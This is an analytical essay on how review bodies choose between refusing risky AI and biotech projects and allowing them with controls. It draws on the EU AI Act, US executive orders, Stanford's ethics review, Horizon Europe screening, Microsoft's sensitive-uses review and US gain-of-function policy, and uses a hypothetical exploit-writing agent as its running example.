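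Rules also handle borderline cases badly. The example rule would forbid the flaw-finding agent, which aims to protect people, but allow an agent that described each flaw so precisely that a competent criminal could write the attack in an afternoon. Kaplow treats this as partly a separate problem, because it depends on how detailed the law is as well as on when lawmakers decide its content. A company could add an exception for attacks that never leave an isolated machine and still have a rule.

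The choice between rules and standards is therefore different from the choice between refusal and controls:

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuse any tool that produces working attacks on other people's software | Refuse any tool that poses an unacceptable danger |
| Controls | A named person must approve each target | The company must take reasonable care of the attacks |

Precise controls can give a committee much of the predictability it wants, while a vague ban, such as one on "manipulative" AI, provides little.

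A rule based on computing power would probably miss the flaw-finding agent, since the company could adapt an existing model with very little extra training. The attraction of such rules is that computing power can be quantified before a project starts. Raman and colleagues report that it has become the usual first measure for identifying models that need more oversight, although there is no standardised way to measure it.

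### Precaution

The precautionary principle holds that people should not wait for certainty before guarding against a serious danger. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers its weak versions sensible. One of these, the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments that face serious or irreversible environmental damage from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This version does not favor refusal over controls, because either might be cost-effective. A stronger version, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry", advises caution until somebody establishes safety. A committee that applied it strictly would refuse the flaw-finding agent, because nobody can establish at the screening stage that the agent is safe.

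Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle mainly because precautions create dangers of their own. If the committee refuses the agent, some flaws will stay open for longer, and a criminal may use one to shut down a hospital. A principle that forbids any choice that might lead to serious harm would forbid both building the agent and refusing to build it, so it wouldn't help the committee decide.

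In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes his own alternative, which consists of two principles. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when harm can't be undone and regulators don't know its size or likelihood. He advises them to buy an "option", which means accepting a loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The loss might be a year's delay and the benefits missed during it. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic.

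Irreversibility gives a committee a reason to lean towards refusal, because a refused company can apply again next year but nobody can recall a leaked attack. However, a conditional pass also lets the committee decide later, as long as the company takes no irreversible step before the full review. Waiting is also more useful if someone learns something in the meantime, and a refusal that stops all the research may leave the committee knowing no more a year later. Sunstein's first principle therefore supports forbidding particular steps, such as producing attacks on real software, more than it supports refusing the whole proposal.

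The worst case raises a similar question, since strict controls are special precautions too. To justify refusal, a committee also has to believe that no control short of refusal is known to work. This may well be true for some proposals, but for others the committee would be assuming it.

### Whether someone else will build it

If a company's application is refused, a less careful rival may build the same thing. Governments also use this argument. Whittlestone and Clarke note that the US justified not banning autonomous weapons by saying that China was unlikely to ban them.

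Whether refusal reduces the danger depends largely on whether the rival would build the agent only if the applicant doesn't, or in either case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disastrous theft is 2% if the applicant builds the agent and 10% if a careless rival does. If the rival would build one only when the applicant doesn't, refusal increases the danger whenever the rival is more than 20% likely to build one after a refusal. If the rival will build one regardless, the applicant's agent adds its own risk of theft to the rival's. Going ahead could reduce the total danger only if the applicant's agent got enough flaws repaired before anyone could exploit them.

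Projects also differ in how easily others can copy them. Many people could build an agent on a model that is free to download. Miotti, by contrast, was writing about the most advanced systems, which only a few companies could develop and which needed expensive hardware concentrated in a few places. To deal with rivals abroad, he proposes measures that a company committee cannot take: a treaty, with export controls on hardware for countries that stay out and technical help for those that join.

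Applicants have an interest in believing that a worse rival will do the project if they don't, so a committee should ask who the rival is and how far its work has progressed. The existence of a rival also doesn't justify a project whose purpose is wrong. For example, it would be wrong for a police force to track an ethnic minority even if another force would otherwise do it more crudely.

### Defensive work and early lines

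Broad bans can block research meant to reduce the danger. Researchers testing whether a safeguard can contain a dangerous agent need such an agent, or a good imitation, to try it on. Whittlestone and Clarke observe that a technology's benefits and risks sometimes have the same source. Where an outright ban is not feasible, they suggest limiting access to a powerful capability, for example by not publishing all the code behind it.

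If a ban exempts defensive work, anyone can claim the exemption by calling their work defensive. Miotti avoids this by exempting only the consortium he proposes, whatever its research is said to be for. Inspectors could check this more easily, but defensive researchers everywhere else would have to stop. A company could do something similar on a small scale by allowing attack research only by a named team on a named network.

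People who set a limit early have to do so with poor information. Miotti recommended an initial cap of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT. Developers have since gone well past that cap, and many people use the resulting models for ordinary office work. If governments had adopted the cap and never changed it, those models would be illegal outside the consortium. Anyone who finds most of them acceptable will consider the cap a serious mistake. Miotti might not, because he worried that more computing power would soon produce systems that nobody could control. He also expected the consortium to revise the cap, since better algorithms make models more powerful for the same amount of computing.

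Raman and colleagues accept that early lines will be rough, and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. An expiry date can limit the damage from a bad line. For example, a committee could refuse attack-writing agents for twelve months and state what evidence would change its mind. This is close to a conditional pass, except that the company cannot begin the work in the meantime. A committee that knows too little to draw a line may also know too little to choose the right controls instead.

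### Four tests for where the line sits

**Wrongful purpose.** The committee asks whether the project would still be wrong if everything worked as planned. This test extends the UN wording that Randolph and Rotenberg cite from the use of a system to the decision to build one. The flaw-finding agent passes because its purpose is to get software repaired. If the company planned to sell the attacks to the highest bidder, the committee could refuse the project without considering security.

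**Harm before controls can act.** A project fails this test if serious harm could happen before any safeguard takes effect. The test is inferred from Miotti's case for deciding before development, narrowed by the reply that some controls can start early. The agent passes while it works only on practice programs. On real software it fails unless containment is already in place, because each attack is usable as soon as the agent writes it. An outside team can test the containment with a harmless dummy file before the agent writes anything dangerous. The committee can therefore refuse work on real software for now and let the rest go on to full review.

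A project could be refused at screening if it risks an irreversible catastrophe and no control for that risk has been demonstrated. This ground is an inference that combines the requirement for adequate safeguards in the Seoul commitments and the draft EU code with Sunstein's emphasis on irreversible and catastrophic harm. "Demonstrated" must mean that the control has worked on something comparable. Applicants have not yet built their own safeguards at this stage, so requiring proof that those safeguards work would rule out every dangerous proposal.

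The agent is a hard case under this test because organisations have plenty of experience keeping secret files on isolated networks, but even expert ones have lost them. The WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals in England in 2017, spread using an attack that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and then lost. A committee could reasonably refuse an agent that would stockpile hundreds of such attacks but allow one that holds a single attack at a time and destroys it after the repair.

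**Controls that depend on outsiders.** The last test is whether the safeguards rely on people the applicant cannot direct. This test is inferred from the example, in which the company can keep its attacks secure, but only the maintainers can fix the software and only users can install the fix. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it.

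The agent clearly fails this test, but that is a weak reason to refuse the project, since the safety of most medicines also depends on doctors and patients whom the manufacturer cannot direct. It is a better reason to narrow the project. The committee might allow the agent to work only on programs that update automatically and whose maintainers have agreed in advance to a deadline for repairs.

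## Bans and control duties in law

Legislators must decide in advance, without seeing individual projects, whether to ban them or require controls. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does both. Article 5 bans certain practices. Article 6 identifies high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet a list of requirements. One requirement, in Article 9, is to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. Most other systems face only transparency rules or no special duties.

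The Act applies later than a screening committee's decision would, because its bans take effect when someone puts a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. The European Commission also reads "putting into service" as including in-house development, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. A company could therefore probably train a system that it could never lawfully sell in Europe, and someone could then steal the model.

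### From Article 5 to Article 9

A company checking a proposal against the Act would start with Article 5, which originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways
- social scoring
- predicting from profiling alone whether an individual will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
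- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as political opinions
- identifying people remotely in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

These bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce them from 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action.

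If no ban applies, the company checks whether the system is high-risk under Article 6. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk group if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes this assessment itself, although it has the most to gain from a low classification. It must document the assessment before release and register the system.

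*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first route in July 2026. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Commission's guidelines on classification under Article 6 were still a draft when the Omnibus came out, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

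Article 9 of the AI Act (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the system's intended use, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add what it learns after release. It should remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, put controls on those it cannot remove, and give users the information and training they need. It must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the whole system, must be "judged to be acceptable".

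For screening purposes, a high-risk classification is a conditional pass. Article 9 can still lead to a refusal, because a provider that cannot reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level cannot lawfully sell the system. However, the article does not define an acceptable level or specify who decides. The British safety regulator HSE publishes numerical limits for risks of death, but under Article 9 the provider will usually make the first judgement.

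Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Read literally, it leaves out risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which would be among the best reasons to refuse a project. Article 82 partly fills this gap by letting authorities act against a system that presents a risk even though it complies with the Act, but only once the system is on the market.

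The Omnibus delayed the start of the control duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components and other regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even after those dates, a provider can keep selling a type of system that it lawfully put on the market beforehand, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The bans needed much less preparation. A company can hardly prove that its controls are adequate before the criteria are set, but it can stop scraping facial images without a technical standard.

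### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software infers people's feelings from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Whether the Act bans a program or classes it as high-risk depends on where and why it is used. The ban, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers AI that infers emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" unless the system is for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is high-risk because it is on the Annex III list.

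In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the bans. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices under the EU Artificial Intelligence* report examples from the guidelines. The table combines these examples with the general rule for medical and safety systems.

| Proposed use | Treatment |
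|---|---|
| A supermarket films its staff to see whether they look happy | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its workers' emotions by webcam and voice | Banned |
| An employer reads applicants' emotions during recruitment | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | Outside the ban, but high-risk |
| An employer offers the software for personal training and keeps the data from HR | Allowed by the guidelines |
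| A school or employer uses a system for medical or safety reasons | Excepted from the ban, but high-risk |
| A system warns a pilot who is getting tired | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students have less power than the institutions that would monitor them. Better software might answer the scientific objection, but it would not change this imbalance of power.

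The imbalance of power explains where the law draws the line better than weak science alone, because workers can't easily leave the camera's view, while customers can usually hang up. The software is just as unreliable when it listens to customers, and an unreliable system could do more damage in a medical or safety role than in a survey of staff morale. Legislators evidently thought that medical and safety benefits could outweigh the imbalance of power, so the ban is less absolute than one based on a purpose that is wrong in every setting.

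The exception also gives applicants a reason to describe their projects in terms that fit it. An employer that isn't allowed to monitor morale might propose the same cameras as a way to prevent stress. Under the guidelines, however, general monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify as a medical or safety use. A screening committee that allows exceptions by purpose would need a similar check on what the applicant will actually do with the output.

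From December 2027, the Act will require the Article 9 process for the call centre that listens to its customers. Until then, this use is neither banned nor subject to the high-risk duties, but data protection law still applies and may prohibit a particular version of it. According to the European Union, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems whose assessment may involve an outside body.

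### Close cases under the guidelines

The guidelines treat the banned and high-risk groups as closely related. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that most systems that escape a ban through an exception will count as high-risk, while a high-risk system can become a banned practice because of how someone uses it. Credit scoring, for example, is normally high-risk, but it becomes social scoring if it meets the conditions in Article 5, which concern treating people badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to their behaviour. A bank that scores applicants on their income and debts would stay in the high-risk group, but a bank that lowers their scores because of the people they associate with might fall under the ban.

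The Commission also expects providers not to release systems, including general-purpose ones, that are "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a banned way. Responsibility depends on whether the provider or the user is better placed to prevent the harm. Some companies will therefore need safeguards to avoid falling under a ban.

Article 5 is therefore less simple than it looks. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that applying the article takes a case-by-case assessment and that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. A company whose plans come close to a ban may need a lawyer, and the lawyer may not know whether the ban applies.

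### The 2026 bans on sexual imagery

The Omnibus added two prohibited practices to Article 5: generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and generating or altering child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The European Union says it acted because such systems, including "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs, had become widely used.

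A provider breaks either ban in one of two situations. In the first, producing the material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the system was not built for this, but:

- producing the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result
- users can get it without significant technical changes
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse

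A person or company using the system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

The article therefore uses both a ban and a controls requirement to address the same harm. It bans apps built to undress strangers in images, whatever filters they have, but allows general image generators that could do the same thing if their safeguards are good enough. The preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

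The law is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, but the preamble accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, provided they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A filter that stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts would still let 100 through on a service that receives a million. Neither the article nor the preamble gives a failure rate that would settle whether such a filter complies.

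To protect legitimate work, the preamble says that the bans should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. It also allows people to test whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material, where national law gives them a defence. This testing exemption is narrower than one for "defensive research", so it would be harder to abuse.

These additions also show why a list of bans is limited as evidence. Before July 2026, Article 5 did not mention nudification apps, although they were already hurting people. A statute shows which practices legislators had agreed to ban by a certain date, but not whether they chose correctly. Judging that would require comparing the harm a ban prevented with the useful projects it stopped, and there is little to compare while no authority has announced a case.

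### A count of prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

Other governments might have set different limits. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules on general-purpose AI in influential jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. Their sample included the EU, Brazil, Japan, Kenya, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

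Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction. They used an eight-step procedure to decide which documents to include, and kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They then extracted the relevant provisions, often with help from AI models, and recorded where a completed search had found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

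The researchers found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by target. Ninety prohibit a use, such as scraping faces for a database. Another 24 prohibit a capability, meaning something a system can do regardless of how anyone uses it, and 13 prohibit a harmful outcome. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones, though that fifth is only about five prohibitions. The difference in detection is small. About half of the use-based prohibitions name a way to detect breaches, compared with two fifths of the capability-based ones.

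Schwab and colleagues consider the emphasis on use a weakness, because testers can look for a capability before release, while authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. A screening committee could likewise use a capability ban to stop the flaw-finding agent at the proposal stage, whatever the company says it will do with the attacks. But a capability ban needs a threshold for how much ability is too much, and none of the 127 prohibitions gives one.

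Even among the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 do not specify any way to detect a breach. Across all 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect one, and most of the rest rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself. Only about eight (14% of those that mention detection) identify an outside monitor.

A ban may be monitored even if its text doesn't say who will do it. Many absolute prohibitions are in criminal law, and a law against burglary doesn't usually explain how the police will find burglars. But a burglary has a victim who can call the police. When a company secretly trains a forbidden capability, there may be nobody outside the company who knows, so the lack of a monitor is a more serious defect in a ban on building something.

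Only one of the prohibitions concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. None of the twenty jurisdictions therefore specifically bans the flaw-finding agent, although ordinary hacking laws would apply if it attacked other people's computers without permission. In the EU, the provider of the underlying model might have duties of its own. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and Article 55 requires its provider to carry out adversarial testing.

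Controls in these jurisdictions are often weaker than the bans. The researchers found 136 provisions about evaluating models or verifying claims about them, but only six are in binding law. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, while 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party. The great majority specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. A full review could not reject a project based on such a test, because any result would comply with the rule.

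Two of the six binding provisions, Article 55 and one in South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty on a developer, which is inconsistent with its own account of Korea. The paper is a working draft, so a later version may resolve this.

The study's percentages have three main limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results do not represent the world. They excluded defence and national security, where rules on weapons and cyberattacks may well exist. They also counted only the text of documents, not what authorities do. One Japanese expert told them that companies understand non-binding ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a count of binding laws would miss that pressure.

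### Controls for US federal agencies

The US government has a controls requirement for its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget set it out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test it before deployment
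- complete an impact assessment
- monitor it for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer remedies or appeals to people it affects
- consult users and the public

The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place. An agency that can't adequately reduce the risks must safely stop using the system. It can return to the project if it finds better controls.

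An agency can also proceed without meeting every requirement if it runs a limited pilot or if its chief AI officer waives a practice. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or would seriously obstruct critical operations. Waivers make sense for an emergency service that would otherwise have to switch off a useful warning system. They also let the agency that wants the system excuse itself, though it must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, recommends a similar public log for a newer procedure, the government's review of private companies' models before release.

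### Executive Order 14409 and the Anthropic suspension

President Trump created this review in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework for examining new models. A developer would let the government try out a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to the public. Participation is voluntary. De Mooy explains that a president can't create a new licensing regime by executive order unless a law already grants the power. She suspects that developers take part because resisting would be worse for them.

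Export control law gave the government a stronger tool. In June 2026 it used an export control order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most advanced models from the AI developer Anthropic. After nineteen days and a security agreement, it allowed the models back on conditions. The suspension was therefore closer to HSE's treatment of an intolerable risk, where the operator can come back with better controls, than to a categorical refusal.

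The agreement is weak evidence that the conditions made the models safe enough. The government might have been satisfied by real improvements, or it might have decided that a longer shutdown would do too much harm. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because there were no published criteria for ending the suspension.

The case also shows how disruptive a late refusal can be. Universities, health systems and banks build services on such models, and De Mooy describes customers discovering without warning that the government could switch off an important supplier. A refusal at the screening stage would not have disrupted these customers, because they would not yet have depended on the models. But the government would have had to decide before anyone could test the finished models.

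OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less severely affected in the same period. The company released it gradually over two weeks, starting with approved organisations. About 100 organisations had such access by August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Restricting access can reduce the danger from a powerful model while letting some people benefit. Without published criteria, it can also favour politically connected companies over smaller firms and independent researchers.

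De Mooy accepts that reviewing advanced models before release is reasonable. She mainly criticizes the review for having no published criteria, defined timelines or clear way to appeal. In August 2026 the White House said it would keep the framework secret, and the administration had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. A developer therefore can't predict whether the government will review its model, or what the model would have to do to pass.

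Some secrecy may be justified, because publishing the exact tests could help developers prepare for them and attackers learn from them. De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the testing methods classified. She cites export controls on encryption, where companies could look up which key lengths required permission while the government's methods stayed secret. The comparison is imperfect, since anyone can count the bits in a key but measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks takes judgement. Still, the government could name the kinds of ability that trigger a review without revealing the test questions.

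De Mooy also proposes a fixed set of decisions: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each would come with written reasons. If officials didn't decide in time, the developer could release the model. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Miotti would put it on the developer. If thirty days of testing were inconclusive, the developer could release the model under De Mooy's proposal unless officials could justify a delay or restriction.

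## Records of review bodies that screen risky projects

The records of four review bodies offer some evidence of how often reviewers refuse projects in practice, which a count of prohibitions like the one by Schwab and colleagues doesn't show. Stanford University reviews proposals for AI research, the European Commission reviews research grants of all kinds, and Microsoft reviews its own sensitive uses of AI. The US government reviews experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. These experiments aren't AI projects, but they are feasible and could kill many people. American officials have moved between refusing and controlling them since 2014.

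### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

US universities have institutional review boards to protect research participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so many decline to review AI research that has no human participants. A group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine the risks to society that these boards do not consider.

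*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a review that its founders made a condition of funding from Stanford's AI institute. Applicants attach a statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The institute judges the proposals on merit and sends the review panel only those it wants to fund. At least two faculty members from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying. It can recommend funding at once, ask the researchers to respond, or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision, but it releases no money until the review is complete.

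In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals:

| | Large grants | Seed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 6 | 35 |
| Researchers asked to respond | 6 | 10 |
| Proposals refused | 0 | 0 |

The panel eventually supported all 41 projects. Bernstein and colleagues say this meant the projects had appropriate plans for reducing their risks, not that they were free of risk. They designed the panel to coach researchers more than to judge them, so they expected few refusals. The panelists disagreed about how aggressively to recommend rejection.

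The commitments that satisfied the panel varied in strength. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and test them on diverse groups of students. Another team proposed a sensor to detect stress at work. The team recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use it for surveillance, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After meeting one of the panel's chairs, the researchers promised to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this appropriate to the level of risk. An employer could still build a version without those features, although the EU's AI Act would probably forbid using it on staff.

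By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Scholars connected with the panel and the institute submitted that document to the US National Science Foundation. Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61% of the institute's projects.

One of these projects closely resembles the flaw-finding agent. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic, which could help manufacturers avoid poisons but also help poisoners find them. The researchers promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panelists encouraged them to do more because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They returned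 to the ESR, which began developing its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The panel could hardly require a proven control, because nobody it or the researchers consulted seemed to have one. Stanford HAI does not say whether the researchers went ahead with the algorithm.

When no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel explains to the researchers why it thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and informs the funder. Stanford HAI gives no count of these cases, so the number of refusals after the first year is unknown.

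There is better evidence that the review changes projects. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed-grant projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the ESR had influenced their design. The sample is small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again, which suggests that the burden on researchers is acceptable. Their willingness is little evidence of safety, because the panel had supported all of their projects.

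### The European Commission's ethics screening

The European Commission screens far more proposals through Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) describes the stages. Every applicant completes an ethics self-assessment. Ethics experts then screen the proposals on the main or reserve list for funding, and some of these go on to a fuller assessment. Further checks may follow during the project.

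In the screening described in 2022 slides from the European Commission, two experts read the whole proposal and the self-assessment. They can clear the project, clear it with conditions such as appointing an ethics adviser, or send it to the full assessment if it raises serious or complex issues. They therefore cannot refuse a project themselves. A panel of outside experts carries out the full assessment and can withhold clearance from a proposal with unresolved ethical concerns, according to *Ethics Appraisal Process*, a guide from BBMRI-ERIC, a European network of biobanks.

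Some conditions must be met before the grant agreement is signed, and the University of Bergen tells its researchers to act on these immediately. As at Stanford, the reviewers have the most influence just before the money arrives.

In October 2023 FFG, Austria's research funding agency, presented figures on the results of the ethics assessment. About 57% of eligible proposals raised at least one ethics issue. Of the projects with signed grants, 89.71% had received clearance, 10.19% had received conditional clearance, and 0.09% had no label. Because a project that fails the ethics assessment never gets a signed grant, the figures for signed grants don't show how often the experts refuse proposals.

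The share of conditional clearances also depends on how the Commission defines a condition. Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, experts turned ethics issues into requirements that became part of the contract. Under Horizon Europe, they flag most issues without setting requirements, and write specific requirements only when the issues are serious or complex. The share of projects with conditions would therefore have fallen even if the projects and the experts' opinions had stayed the same. FFG warns that clearance does not free researchers from ethics obligations, because their own declarations become part of the project description. Many cleared projects therefore proceed under commitments that another review body might have called conditions.

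### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing about its own practices, distinguishes "restricted" from "sensitive" uses among risky uses of AI. The company's Office of Responsible AI sets specific restrictions on restricted uses, usually on development or deployment. For sensitive uses, employees must notify the office and take extra governance steps. This resembles the choice between a rule and a case-by-case review, although restricted uses aren't necessarily forbidden.

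Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives three criteria for a sensitive use. Its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights

Because misuse counts, these criteria deal with the main worry about the flaw-finding agent more directly than the Australian screening questions do.

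Microsoft's reviewers have processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them (over 450) between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of these recent cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft breaks these cases down by technology and type of customer but not by outcome, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them.

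In May 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. If accurate, the claim shows only that refusal is possible. Microsoft gives more detail about successes, such as a memory feature that was deployed after going through the Sensitive Uses review. A company has an obvious reason to prefer such examples, because describing a refused product tells the public that its staff wanted to build something dangerous.

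Microsoft calls the process a "pre-release" review, although it says its experts are also getting involved earlier in development. The timing matters because projects become harder to stop as they near launch, and a total of 450 cases could include both two-page ideas and products a month from release.

### US review of pathogen research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties. In 2011, for example, two laboratories modified bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists do such work to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines, but a modified virus could escape from the laboratory.

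In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This was a categorical refusal, but it was temporary and covered only a few viruses. In 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. Scientists could again get funding for such experiments if reviewers accepted the benefits and safeguards.

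The NSABB (2023), the board that advises the government on biosecurity, later examined the 2017 arrangements. It considered the extra review generally appropriate but warned that the government could overlook some research that needed it. It wanted officials to consider what an experiment might produce, regardless of the method, and to give scientists and their institutions a bigger role in spotting dangerous work. The main weakness was therefore in deciding what to review, since reviewers cannot refuse a project they never receive.

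In 2024 the government issued a new policy that combined this review with older rules on research that others could misuse. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that there was no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties. Most of the rules were conditions on federal funding, which is probably why the executive branch could change them so quickly.

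The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research, followed in June 2025 with instructions on terminating or suspending such work, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. If this is right, a rule meant for potential pandemics stopped a lot of research that was much less dangerous.

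### The 2026 pathogen policy

The permanent policy came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends "potential" cases to an independent review body. Under the policy, research is dangerous if it is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one.

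A scientist whose project may need review must first analyse the risks and benefits with a committee at their institution. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides. After approval, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If the research turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

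This differs from an ordinary conditional pass because the plan must change the experiment so that no dangerous research takes place. The policy explicitly states that the plan is not a way to allow such research. A scientist can't get a forbidden experiment approved by moving it to a more secure laboratory. If a company committee treated the flaw-finding agent the same way, storing the attacks more securely wouldn't help. The company would have to redesign the agent so that it never wrote working attacks, perhaps by having it describe each flaw in general terms.

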